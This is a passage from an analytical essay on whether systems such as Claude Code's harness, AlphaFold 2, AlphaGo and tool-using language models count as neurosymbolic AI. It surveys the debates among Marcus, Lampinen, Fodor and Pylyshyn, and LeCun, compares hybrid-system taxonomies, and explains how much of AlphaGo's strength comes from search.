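The comparison with classical AI is much weaker. The 486 branch points come from a standard measure of code complexity, which counts the places where a program can branch, and they don't have to be rules about how to write software. gentic.news (2026) reports that the function contained the loop that runs the agent, along with code for handling interruptions, limiting the rate of requests, signing in to Amazon's cloud service and managing connections to outside tools. That article is labelled as AI-generated, so the list needs checking against the code. If the list is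 right, most of these are routine jobs that no one would have given to a language model, so they can't show that Anthropic had lost faith in the model's pattern matching.

IF-THEN statements alone don't make a program classical AI. The rules in a 1970s medical expert system encoded medical knowledge, such as which symptoms suggest which infection, whereas a rule that stops Claude Code when the user presses Ctrl-C contains no knowledge about programming.

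Other parts of the harness support Marcus's argument better. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code enforces a sequence of research, synthesis, implementation and verification. It also restricts which tools its sub-agents can use. These rules shape how the system works, and they suggest that Anthropic doesn't leave everything to the model's judgement.

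Agents differ in how much their rules decide. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three others: OpenAI's Codex CLI, OpenCode and a small research prototype called Ark. All three run a simple loop in which the language model chooses the next tool, and the software runs it and returns the result to the model. The loop is symbolic code, but the model makes the most important choice at each step. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, ended its pilot study with nine design features to compare, including how an agent stores its state, finds relevant files and shortens a long history. These features are mostly ordinary software engineering, and none is a logic engine.

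The leak gives no real support to the claim that Claude Code is better *because* it is neurosymbolic. Source code shows how a program works, but not how much worse the results would be without a given part. One could test that by running the same model in a minimal loop and an older model in the full harness, then comparing the results on the same tasks. Marcus cites no such test, and he doesn't say what Claude Code is better than.

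The available comparison doesn't favour Marcus's view. *Harness Engineering* says that Codex originally let the model organise the work, while Claude Code prescribed how to organise it. Codex has since added more structure, including a planning mode, which suggests that OpenAI found some structure useful. But the study reports strong results for both and finds that they now differ mainly in how they guarantee safety. The way Marcus praises Claude Code may also be a sign of the network's importance. In a follow-up essay, he says he is impressed by Claude Code "in particular version 4.6", which is a version number of the Claude model, whereas the leaked harness was version 2.1.88.

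His advice to investors, that bits of symbolic AI can do a lot more than scaling alone, depends on this unsupported step. The leak is equally consistent with the view that better models accounted for most of the improvement and the harness made them usable.

### AlphaFold 2 as a disputed case

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is harder to classify. Its input is a protein's sequence of amino acids, written as a string of letters. Conventional search programs look through databases for related sequences and for known structures that could serve as templates. A large neural network then turns the sequence and the search results into three-dimensional coordinates. DeepMind trained the whole network, from inputs to coordinates, by gradient descent on proteins with known structures. A conventional physics program can then move the atoms slightly to remove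 impossible contacts, but this doesn't make the structure noticeably more accurate.

The designers also built geometry into the network. It moves the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid unit. It updates its information about a pair of amino acids using each one's relation to a third, because the distances between three points constrain one another. Late in training, a penalty discourages impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms. The designers chose these constraints, but the network still had to learn how sequences fold.

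Marcus lists AlphaFold as neurosymbolic without qualification. Belle and Marcus are more careful, calling it a differentiable approach whose geometric constraints and background knowledge are "very much in the spirit of neuro-symbolic modelling". AlphaFold's penalty gives their view some support because it works like semantic loss, but it is calculated from distances and angles, not derived from a logical sentence.

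Built-in geometry is an even less convincing reason to call a network neurosymbolic. Most image-recognition networks have a comparable built-in assumption that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. If such assumptions made a network neurosymbolic, nearly all image classifiers would qualify.

On the broad definition, AlphaFold 2 is neurosymbolic because the programs that search its databases compare strings of letters by explicit rules, and the network relies heavily on what they find. This is a better argument than the one Belle and Marcus make. But the symbolic part only collects evidence for the network, which predicts the protein's structure, so the example provides little evidence about whether networks need symbolic help with reasoning.

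### Does the definition exclude anything?

If any network joined to symbolic code is neurosymbolic, almost every product with a network in it qualifies. A phone's camera app uses a network to find faces and ordinary code to draw boxes around them. A spam filter might use a network to estimate the probability that a message is spam and a rule to move the message if that probability is above 0.9. Marcus writes of the symbolic tradition that "all of the world's software relies on it", and people use networks only through software. He also doubts that GPT-4 was a pure language model, because he suspects its guardrails included symbolic filters. If such filters are enough, adding a list of banned words to a chatbot would make it neurosymbolic.

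Marcus can reply that he was always arguing against the idea that networks would be enough by themselves. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he said there was no need to abandon deep learning and called it "one tool among many". In his 2024 essay, he described a choice between abandoning language models and using them as components in larger systems that reason and plan better. When asked why he treated the labs' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as a failure, he answered on X that he didn't. So it would be unfair to accuse him of embracing hybrids only after they succeeded. And if the opposing claim is that networks need no symbolic help, it makes sense to have a word that covers every kind of symbolic help.

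The reply works only if the symbolic part supplies something the network lacks. The camera app's network would find faces just as well without the box-drawing code, so the app is not evidence that networks alone are not enough. AlphaGo's search might be evidence of that, depending on how well its networks play without it.

The opposing claim also matters. Marcus quotes Hinton as saying, in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything." If a language model solves a puzzle by writing and running a Python program, Marcus would count this against Hinton because the answer came from symbolic code, but Hinton's defenders could reply that deep learning wrote the code.

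## The view that a network using tools is still deep learning

Andrew Lampinen develops this reply in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. He starts with a recent result in which a general-purpose language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical claim that had been open for almost 90 years. The model probably wrote equations or programs, and it may have used a solver to check its answer. Lampinen thinks this matters no more than it would if a human mathematician had used the same tools.

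### Why Lampinen puts the intelligence in the network

The argument begins with Lampinen's view that people learn formal symbol manipulation with effort and aren't born with it. In his first published study, he and his colleagues taught people about cyclic groups, which work like the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. After working through a few examples, the participants scored near chance on questions about the rules that all such groups obey. Professional mathematicians make mistakes too, and the Jacobian Conjecture was notorious for its failed proofs. Such errors would be surprising if human reasoning relied on a built-in logic engine.

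Formal reasoning is hard, so it helps to write it out as equations or programs. With practice, people can then do some of the same work mentally, though only approximately. Lampinen argues that the same is true of language models, which can call a program when they need an exact result and can partly internalise what the program does, but remain fallible.

The last part of the argument is that finding a proof takes more than formal rules. The rules determine which steps are allowed, but there are far too many allowed steps to try them all, so mathematicians choose among them by experience and a feel for what the symbols mean. Lampinen quotes the Fields medalist Paul Cohen, who said that productive thinking requires "all the intuitive and informal methods of reasoning at one's disposal". If the network supplies this judgement, the symbolic program is a useful tool but not the source of the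 intelligence.

The recent mathematical results don't really test that conclusion. As Lampinen acknowledges, we don't fully know how the models found their proofs, and he would conclude the same thing whether or not they used a solver. The results do count against an older view he attacks, that neural networks are suited to perception and symbolic programs to thought.

### Multiplication with pencil and paper

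Lampinen traces his position to *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection published in 1986 by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group. They were connectionists, meaning they modelled the mind with neural networks. One chapter, *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, tries to explain how people can do logic if their basic mental operations aren't logical.

The chapter's main example is 343 × 822. Hardly anyone can see the answer immediately, but people can learn to write one number above the other and see that the first step is to put a 6 under the right-hand column. The 6 becomes part of the pattern they see, which prompts the next step. They eventually get three rows, 686, 6,860 and 274,400, and add them to get 281,946. Each step requires only pattern recognition, because the intermediate results stay on the page. The chapter describes this as "real symbol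 processing" and suggests that it is the main kind people can do.

With experience, people can imagine symbols on paper instead of writing them down. For example, if all A are B and no C are B, one can draw a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, with a circle for C outside both, and see that no A is C. Someone who has drawn enough of these diagrams can solve the problem by picturing one. On this account, people learn to reason with symbols in their heads by practicing with symbols on the page.

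The chapter offers this as an account of human thought and calls it "highly speculative". In its tiny model, one network of 67 units chooses a move in tic-tac-toe and a nearly identical one predicts the opponent's reply, so together they can play out an imaginary game. The pair is modular but not hybrid, since both parts are neural. The designers built in units that detect particular patterns, such as two pieces in a row, so the model doesn't show that a network could learn to look ahead by itself.

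### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Two years later, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks were the wrong kind of theory of the mind. They asked readers to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. You could memorise the sentence about Granny's cat being on Uncle Arthur's mat and still not know how to say that it's raining. But any native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity.

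They explained it by structure. Both sentences have the same parts, arranged in the same pattern of noun phrase, verb and noun phrase. People who understand the sentences can also think the corresponding thoughts, so the thoughts must share parts too.

Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves the girl with three units, one for John as the lover, one for loving and one for the girl as the loved. The thought that the girl loves John needs a separate unit for John as the loved, which has no built-in connection to the unit for John as the lover. The network might have both units, but nothing about its design explains why it should.

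Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could be systematic, but they thought it would then be the machinery on which a symbolic process runs, much as a computer's circuits run a program. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, puts the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind, and if it does so by implementing a symbolic language of thought, it isn't an alternative to the symbolic theory.

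One connectionist reply is that networks can have structured representations without being classical symbol systems. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had tried many times to build such networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Paul Smolensky proposed that the rules are a higher-level description of a network satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once, which can look like applying rules in sequence.

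The English past tense shows why one might prefer this account. Most verbs take -ed, but many exceptions form loose families, like "sing" and "ring". A classical model needs a rule and a separate way to handle exceptions, whereas a single network can learn both from examples. Lampinen thinks this ability to combine regular and irregular patterns explains why networks work on so many kinds of problems.

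He also argues that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Adults taught something new may make the systematic generalisation only 70–90% of the time. But the psychological evidence is mixed. *Systematicity* reports strong support for the purely structural generalisations that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. In its simulations, two common kinds of network generalised less well than people did, but a kind designed to process relations overcame this problem.

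Human error is also weaker evidence than Lampinen suggests. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited mental resources, not missing rules. People easily understand the nested clauses in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. The participants who scored near chance on Lampinen's test on cyclic groups might likewise have had an innate capacity for rules but too little memory or practice to apply it.

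### Built in or learned

The practical question for AI is whether developers have to supply the symbolic machinery. Browning and LeCun focused on this question in their 2022 essay *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They agreed with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but thought a network could learn to do so from examples.

Browning and LeCun presented the dispute as a disagreement about human nature. Marcus belongs to a tradition that treats symbol manipulation as innate, and spoken words and written numerals as derived from it. They described an opposing view in which symbols are cultural inventions that people developed to coordinate with one another. Learning to use them draws on more general abilities, including simulating what might happen next. If this is right, a hand-built symbolic module would constrain reasoning unnecessarily.

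The two sides also interpret failures differently. Browning and LeCun reported that the image generator DALL-E, when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. This resembles the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn described, because the right parts appear in the wrong roles. On Browning and LeCun's account, Marcus took such errors as proof that the system had no grasp of structure, while many deep learning researchers saw a partial skill that would improve.

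The models they discussed are now very old. Since then, The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* has described olympiad systems that reportedly solved their problems in ordinary language, though formal verifiers may have helped to train them. This supports the claim that networks can learn a good deal of symbolic reasoning, but it doesn't show how much symbolic software their training needs. Browning and LeCun weren't opposed to hybrids on principle and advised people to use whatever works, but they noted that researchers had built hybrids since the 1980s without finding a "silver bullet".

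### Symbols inside the network

If a network does learn to reason with symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn can still say that it has merely implemented a symbol system. A related argument for symbolic minds is that people combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that these abilities, once some of the best evidence that a mind must be symbolic, are now weaker evidence because modern networks show similar ones.

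This argument is about what networks can do, and behaviour alone can't rule out symbolic machinery inside them. Ellie Pavlick, one of the paper's authors, has sometimes argued that such machinery exists. The blog post *Ellie Pavlick, (How) Does AI Think?* (2026) quotes her describing language models in a talk as "a neural implementation of what is latently a symbolic system". According to the post, she backed away from the statement later in the talk.

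The post also notes that her first example, arithmetic, is a special case. Children pick up language without formal teaching but need years of drill to become fluent at arithmetic. Finding something like an addition procedure inside a language model would therefore fit Lampinen's account well, since the network would have learned to approximate an external procedure.

Researchers can look for such mechanisms by intervening on a network's internal activity. Suppose a network reads "John loves the girl". Researchers find the activity that stands for John, replace it with the activity for Peter, and ask the network who loves the girl. If it now answers "Peter", and the same replacement works when John is the one loved, the network has something like the reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. If every role and every verb needs a different replacement, the network is closer to the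 phrase book. A replacement that works well for common sentences and badly for unusual ones would support Smolensky's picture of rules as approximations.

Even the first result would support both Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that systematic thought needs symbolic structure and Browning and LeCun's claim that nobody has to build that structure in. The second claim matters more for classifying AI systems. A mechanism that gradient descent produced inside a network isn't a separate symbolic component, so finding one wouldn't make a language model a hybrid.

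### Whether LeCun changed sides

In January 2026, Marcus wrote in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* that LeCun's "180 is now complete". LeCun had become founding chair of the technical research board at Logical Intelligence, which Marcus said sounded like a neurosymbolic company. Its stated mission reminded him of a blueprint he had published in 2020.

LeCun's own statement in the company's press release doesn't mention logic or symbols. He said his opinion "has always been" that reasoning should be an optimisation problem, in which a system minimises an energy function. Such a function gives each proposed answer a number, which is low if the answer meets the requirements and high if it doesn't. In sudoku, for instance, a grid with two 7s in the same row would get a high energy, and the system would look for a grid with a lower one. Logical Intelligence's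 *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* adds that its method can score an unfinished chain of reasoning and locate the step that broke a constraint.

Marcus has a point about the company, which also works on formal verification of software. Under the broad definition, a learned energy function combined with a conventional optimiser might also count as neurosymbolic. But none of this means LeCun has changed his mind about whether people should write the symbols and rules by hand.

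His main job supports the same conclusion. He is executive chair of AMI Labs, a startup that builds "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions and use the predictions to choose what to do. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he calls for "new paradigms" and complains that much of Silicon Valley is "LLM-pilled". He disagrees with people who expect large language models to reach human-level intelligence, and he and Browning had already written in 2022 that scaling alone wouldn't be enough. Holding this view doesn't commit anyone to symbolic AI.

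### Search and the bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off. In speech recognition, programs based on expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation.

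Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" names two methods that scale, search and learning, though people often cite it in favour of ever larger neural networks. His first example is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It won by massive search, with little help from learning, and had far more in common with classical AI than with a language model. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* misleadingly summarises the essay when it says that the winning chess programs were "simply fed lots of game data". It also offers the chess program Stockfish as an example of what Sutton overlooks, but Stockfish combines a neural network with a tree of allowable moves, and Sutton recommends both learning and search.

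Sutton criticizes building in knowledge of the subject. His criticism mostly doesn't apply to a search that contains only the rules of a game, or to a Python interpreter, which has no information about the problem the model is being used to solve. It applies more to DeepProbLog, because the programmer supplies the rule for addition. As he would predict, the rule's advantage on one-digit sums nearly disappeared with enough training data, but it remained large on two-digit sums. Sutton's lesson is about what happens as computation grows, so it doesn't help much if someone needs a working system now and has few examples.

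### When the program calls the network

A mathematician using a calculator is not a hybrid. She decides what to calculate and what to do with the answer, and she can ignore an obviously wrong result caused by a mistyped number. A chatbot that runs Python is much the same, because the network writes the program, receives the output and produces the reply.

AlphaGo doesn't fit the comparison, because its search program calls the networks and chooses the move. If either part is a tool, it's the networks. AlphaGo is more like an office that sends each case to an expert, records her opinion and decides by a fixed procedure. Her expertise may be the main reason the decisions are good, but it would be odd to call the whole office an expert using tools.

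Lampinen's essay relies on a similar distinction. In DeepMind's 2024 olympiad system, a language model guided a tree search through formal proofs. He says performance improved when the company removed this "strict symbolic structure", and he treats the improvement as evidence for his view, so he can't consistently describe the 2024 system as just a network with a tool. The tool argument therefore applies much better to chatbots with interpreters than to systems like AlphaGo, even if neural networks supply most of the ability in both.

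Which part calls the other is an imperfect guide, though. Claude Code's harness calls the language model repeatedly, so the symbolic program appears to be in charge, but in a simple agent loop the model still chooses the next action. It is more informative to ask which part decides what happens next and whether one can overrule the other. A proof checker is a tool if the model runs it on a draft and then decides what to do. If the harness discards every proof that the checker rejects, the checker has a veto that a mathematician's calculator lacks.

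The boundary of the system is also less clear than the calculator example suggests. The 1986 chapter calls the external environment "a key extension to our mind", so pencil and paper arguably belong to the system that multiplies 343 by 822. Most people can't do that multiplication without them, even though a pencil has no mathematical insight. Lampinen is asking which part of such a system is intelligent, while Marcus is asking whether the network could do the task alone.

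## The view that systems should be classed by how their parts connect

Some researchers think it is a mistake to give a whole system one label. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures, shows why. One neural network turns a question, such as how many red cubes there are, into a short program. As the program runs, it calls other networks to find out which objects are red and which are cubes. It is therefore hard to say whether the program is a tool of the networks or the networks are tools of the program.

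On this view, a system is best described by its parts and how they connect. In *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, Fenske, Schellhorn and colleagues treat the Concept Learner as one arrangement nested inside another, and they find that most real systems combine several arrangements. Researchers who work this way don't have to settle whether AlphaGo is neurosymbolic, but they need a shared way of describing it, which they don't yet have.

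### Separate, merged or translated

In 1999, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre proposed an early scheme that sorts systems by how easily one can separate their parts. Schmid's *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* summarises its three categories. A modular hybrid has separate neural and symbolic parts. In a unified hybrid, a neural network does all the processing, including work that would normally need explicit rules. A transformational hybrid converts knowledge between symbolic and neural forms, for example by turning rules into a network's starting weights and extracting revised rules after training.

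### Drawing a system as boxes

*Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021) goes into more detail, with a notation for diagrams of hybrid systems. The notation builds on *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019), which borrowed the idea of reusable patterns from software engineering. Each diagram shows data or symbols, the models that use them, and processes such as training and inference. A model is either statistical, like a neural network, or semantic, like a set of rules.

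Their pattern 6b covers systems that recognise something and then reason about it:

1. A training process takes data and produces a statistical model.
2. An inference process applies that model to new data and produces symbols.
3. Another inference process applies a semantic model to the symbols and produces the answer.

The pipeline that adds handwritten digits fits this well, with the adder carrying out the third step. AlphaGo, which is Van Bekkum and colleagues' own example, fits less well because the diagram runs straight from the network to the search, whereas AlphaGo's search calls the networks again at every new position.

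The patterns help reveal similarities between methods with different names. Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss both fit a pattern in which symbolic knowledge guides training, and van Bekkum and colleagues point out that the original papers didn't mention the resemblance.

The definitions also have odd consequences. A hybrid is any combination of the basic patterns except ordinary machine learning and ordinary knowledge-based reasoning, so a program that learns logical rules from logical facts counts as a hybrid, even with no neural network in it. It is also unclear whether a language model is a hybrid. The vocabulary lists text as data, which makes a language model plain machine learning. But van Bekkum and colleagues match Kautz's type 1, whose standard example is a language model, to a pattern for learning from symbols, which would make it a hybrid.

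### Which part depends on which

Kyle Hamilton's scheme is simpler. Hamilton and Ali's version has three types. In a nested system, one part sits inside the other, like the neural networks inside AlphaGo's search. In a cooperative system, neural and symbolic parts learn from each other's errors over repeated rounds. A compiled system builds symbolic knowledge into the network or its loss. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) included a fourth type, sequential, for networks that take in symbolic knowledge as numbers.

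If these categories matter, they should help predict how well systems work. Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues looked for such a link in 59 studies of language processing by counting how many of five goals, including interpretability and learning from less data, each study claimed to meet. Nested systems met 45% of the possible goals, cooperative systems 40%, compiled systems 30% and sequential systems 22%. The review's abstract says that compiled systems met the most goals, which is true of the total but not of the percentage. The figures don't show that any arrangement works better than the others, because only four studies were nested, the goals were self-reported, and nearly every study used a different dataset.

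Fenske and colleagues describe systems along four dimensions, and only the last is about connections:

- Syntax is what the symbolic language can express.
- Semantics is what its symbols mean, for example whether a sentence is simply true or false, has a degree of truth or has a probability.
- Inference is how the system draws conclusions, and whether it does so exactly.
- Integration is how the parts connect. One can call the other (nesting), they can take turns improving a shared result (co-routine), or developers can translate one into a form the other uses (compilation).

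On the digit task, DeepProbLog uses probabilities, computes the answer exactly and calls the network from the logic program. Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth, approximate ordinary logic and compile the rules into the network's computation and loss. The dimensions also constrain one another. If a network outputs ten probabilities and the adder takes a single digit, connecting them requires a conversion step.

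The framework's precision limits it to logic-based systems. Fenske and colleagues leave programs for future work, so a chatbot that runs Python is out of scope. The closest system they discuss is LOGIC-LM, in which a language model translates a problem into logic and a solver works out the answer. But a chatbot reads the Python interpreter's output and can ignore it.

Researchers classify even DeepProbLog, one of the field's standard examples, in different ways. Fenske and colleagues call it nesting and match it to Kautz's type 2, because the logic program calls the network. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb put it in type 3, because the network passes its output to a symbolic system. Van Bekkum and colleagues choose a pattern in which a second trained model does the addition. That seems wrong for the digit task, where the programmer writes the addition rule, and pattern 6b would fit better. Schmid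 counts DeepProbLog as a transformational system that works in both directions. Most of these descriptions are compatible, but they emphasise different features, so anyone who compares results by category has to check which classification was used.

### Compound AI systems

Engineers who build products around language models use the term "compound AI system". Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components. In the version on AIhub, they define a compound AI system as one that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, which can include several calls to models, retrievers or external tools. They contrast this with a single statistical model.

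This definition doesn't mention symbols. A program that uses a language model to generate an answer and then uses the same model to check it would qualify. AlphaGo would also qualify, but not under the definition in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), which requires a large language model.

The term "compound AI system" is still useful for engineering. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses it to group methods for improving systems that backpropagation alone can't train. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) separates the arrangement of the components from the choice of models and settings. A developer can therefore replace the language model and keep the rest of the design, or keep the model and change the rest.

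### Whether to leave modular systems out

Schmid, whose paper appeared at a 2026 AAAI symposium, would exclude modular systems from his taxonomy of hybrids. He argues that modularity has become a universal way to build complex AI, so it no longer identifies a particular kind of hybrid. His examples are AlphaGo, which combines supervised learning, reinforcement learning and tree search, and ChatGPT, which combines self-supervised learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

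He is right that we learn little about a system from knowing that it has modules. But ChatGPT is a poor example, because the two methods he lists are stages in training the same network, not parts that exchange data when someone uses the chatbot.

The best reply to Schmid is that modular systems can be common and still differ in important ways. Nearly all software consists of functions, and programmers still care which function calls which. Hamilton and Ali's approach excludes the uninteresting cases but keeps AlphaGo, because it requires the modules to depend on each other's output. AlphaGo's search uses the networks' output, and the networks evaluate positions supplied by the search. The approach excludes a camera app that draws boxes around faces, because the app's network doesn't depend on the drawing code.

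The boundary of modularity is also unclear. Schmid excludes systems made of "structurally independent" components but includes DeepProbLog. Yet Manhaeve and colleagues moved DeepProbLog's digit network from one program to another without retraining it, which suggests that the parts are fairly independent. Schmid plans to extend his taxonomy to other kinds of hybrid, so he may have excluded these systems partly to limit its scope.

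### Modules without symbols

A diagram of connections doesn't by itself show whether any of the parts is symbolic. *Response to reviewers' comments*, a published reply about another taxonomy, records a dispute over this. The draft taxonomy had listed generative adversarial networks as cooperative systems. In these, one network produces data such as images, and another tries to tell them from real ones. The authors removed the example after reviewers objected that both parts were neural. One reviewer also complained that a new category, "fibring", looked like Kautz's type 2 with several networks instead of one. The authors kept the category, arguing that a symbolic rule coordinates the networks.

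LeCun's 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is a fuller example of a modular design that need not be symbolic. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts what would happen after a given series of actions, and a cost module scores the predicted outcome, with higher scores for worse outcomes. The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, looks for the actions with the lowest cost. Other modules handle memory and set up the system for each task.

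Suppose a robot's planner starts with a rough series of arm movements for picking up a cup, and the world model predicts that the hand will stop two centimetres short. If the world model and the cost function are differentiable, the planner can calculate how to change each movement to reduce the cost, much as training changes a network's weights. The planner is a conventional algorithm, but it adjusts numbers and needs no symbols or logical rules. In chess, where the actions are separate moves, the same design could use a tree search. Both versions would have the same modules, but on the broad view the chess version would clearly be neurosymbolic and the robot version probably wouldn't.

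### Seven systems under four views

An asterisk in the table marks a published classification. The other entries are inferences from each view's definition.

| System | Neurosymbolic, strict sense? | Neurosymbolic, broad sense? | Deep learning, even with tools? | How the parts connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | No | No* | Yes* | Sequential* |
| Language model with code interpreter | No | Yes* | Yes* | Nested, network calls program |
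| AlphaGo | No | Yes* | Only its networks | Nested, search calls networks* |
| MuZero | No | Yes | Only its networks | Nested, search calls networks |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | Yes* | Yes | Database search feeds network; constraints compiled into loss |
| AlphaGeometry | Probably not | Yes* | Only its language model | Parts take turns |
| DeepProbLog | Yes* | Yes | Arguably | Nested, logic calls network* |

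The strict entry for DeepProbLog comes from De Smet and De Raedt. In the broad column, Marcus classified AlphaFold and the plain language model (he was writing about GPT-2), Chollet classified AlphaGo and the model with an interpreter, and Google DeepMind classified AlphaGeometry. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe Kautz's type 1 as standard deep learning, though they note that some may find it a stretch to call it neurosymbolic. Lampinen is the source for the language model with tools. The last column draws on *Response to reviewers’ comments* for language models, Hamilton and colleagues for AlphaGo, and Fenske and colleagues for DeepProbLog.

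The chatbot, a language model with an interpreter, is neurosymbolic in the broad sense and deep learning in Lampinen's sense. The two labels don't conflict, because Marcus and Lampinen are asking different questions. Hamilton and Ali write that few or no nested systems have the neural network on the outside, but this chatbot fits their description of such a system.

AlphaGeometry is the most borderline case on the strict view. Its language model suggests new points and lines for a geometry diagram, and a deduction engine looks for a proof. The suggestions have an exact meaning for the engine, as the strict view requires, but the engine doesn't use the language model's probabilities to calculate how likely a statement is to be true. The system doesn't quite fit Hamilton's cooperative type either, because the parts take turns but don't learn from each other's errors while solving a problem.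 Fenske and colleagues' co-routine is a better match.

AlphaGo and MuZero get the same answers in every column, and their searches call their networks in much the same way, but MuZero is less symbolic. People wrote the rules of Go into AlphaGo, whereas MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learns its own model of how a game works. Van Bekkum and colleagues require a symbol to stand for something in the world, and any operation on symbols to produce new symbols that also do. The positions in AlphaGo's search tree meet this requirement. In MuZero's tree, the moves still stand for real moves, but the positions are arrays of numbers that need not match a real board. Neither diagram shows how much of the playing strength comes from the search, and the only way to find out is to run the networks without it.

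## How much of game-playing strength comes from search

Games are the easiest place to run that experiment, because a trained network can either play its top-ranked move immediately or guide a search for a better one. Researchers report the results as Elo ratings. If a draw counts as half a win, a player who leads by d points should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so a 200-point lead gives about 76%. Each tournament sets its own zero point, so ratings from different tournaments can't safely be compared.

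### One search in AlphaGo

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, so no program can examine every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used two large networks to narrow the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from a position. The search builds a tree of continuations by repeating four steps:

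1. Select: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expand: it adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network assigns a probability to each move from there.
3. Evaluate: it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a "rollout", a quick game that a much simpler policy plays to the end.
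4. Back up: it adds this evaluation to the running average of every move on the path.

In the first step, the program chooses the move a that maximises

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here, s is the position, and Q is the move's average evaluation so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores, and was 5 in AlphaGo's match against the European champion Fan Hui.

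Suppose there are three legal moves and the search has made 100 visits.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Although A has done better so far, the program tries B because the policy network gave it a reasonable probability and the search has rarely visited it. If the value network rates the new position at 0.6 and the rollout ends in a win, the evaluation is 0.8 and B's average rises from 0.10 to 0.14. If later results instead kept B's average at 0.10, the program would return to A once B had 25 visits. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most-visited move, because visit counts are less sensitive to a few outliers than averages are.

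### Taking AlphaGo apart

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts missing.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts, neither large network | 1,457 |
| Search with value network only | 1,655 |
| Full system without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Full system without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Full system without the value network | 2,416 |
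| Full system, one machine | 2,890 |
| Full system, many machines | 3,140 |

AlphaGo's policy network and its search are about equally strong on their own, and the full system is about 1,400 Elo points stronger than either. The share of that strength credited to search depends on which part you add first, so a single percentage would mean little.

The 1,517 figure also understates what a network could do alone, because it is for a policy network trained on human games. A second version, trained further by playing against itself, beat the first in more than 80% of games. Without search, this second network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. Yet the first network worked better inside AlphaGo's search, presumably because human experts choose a wider range of good moves, which gives the search more to compare.

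Playing strength also depends on how fast the network runs, so the network that plays best alone can be a poor choice for search. A larger policy network that averaged its outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69% of games against the standard one when both played without search. Inside the search it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

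Even these "raw" networks relied a little on search. One of their inputs came from a hand-written routine that worked out whether a ladder, a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board, would end in a capture.

### Training a network on its own search

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the rollouts and the ladder routine. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a randomly initialized network that outputs move probabilities p and a value v. They gave the program the rules of Go, including how to score a finished game, and let it play itself with 1,600 simulations per move.

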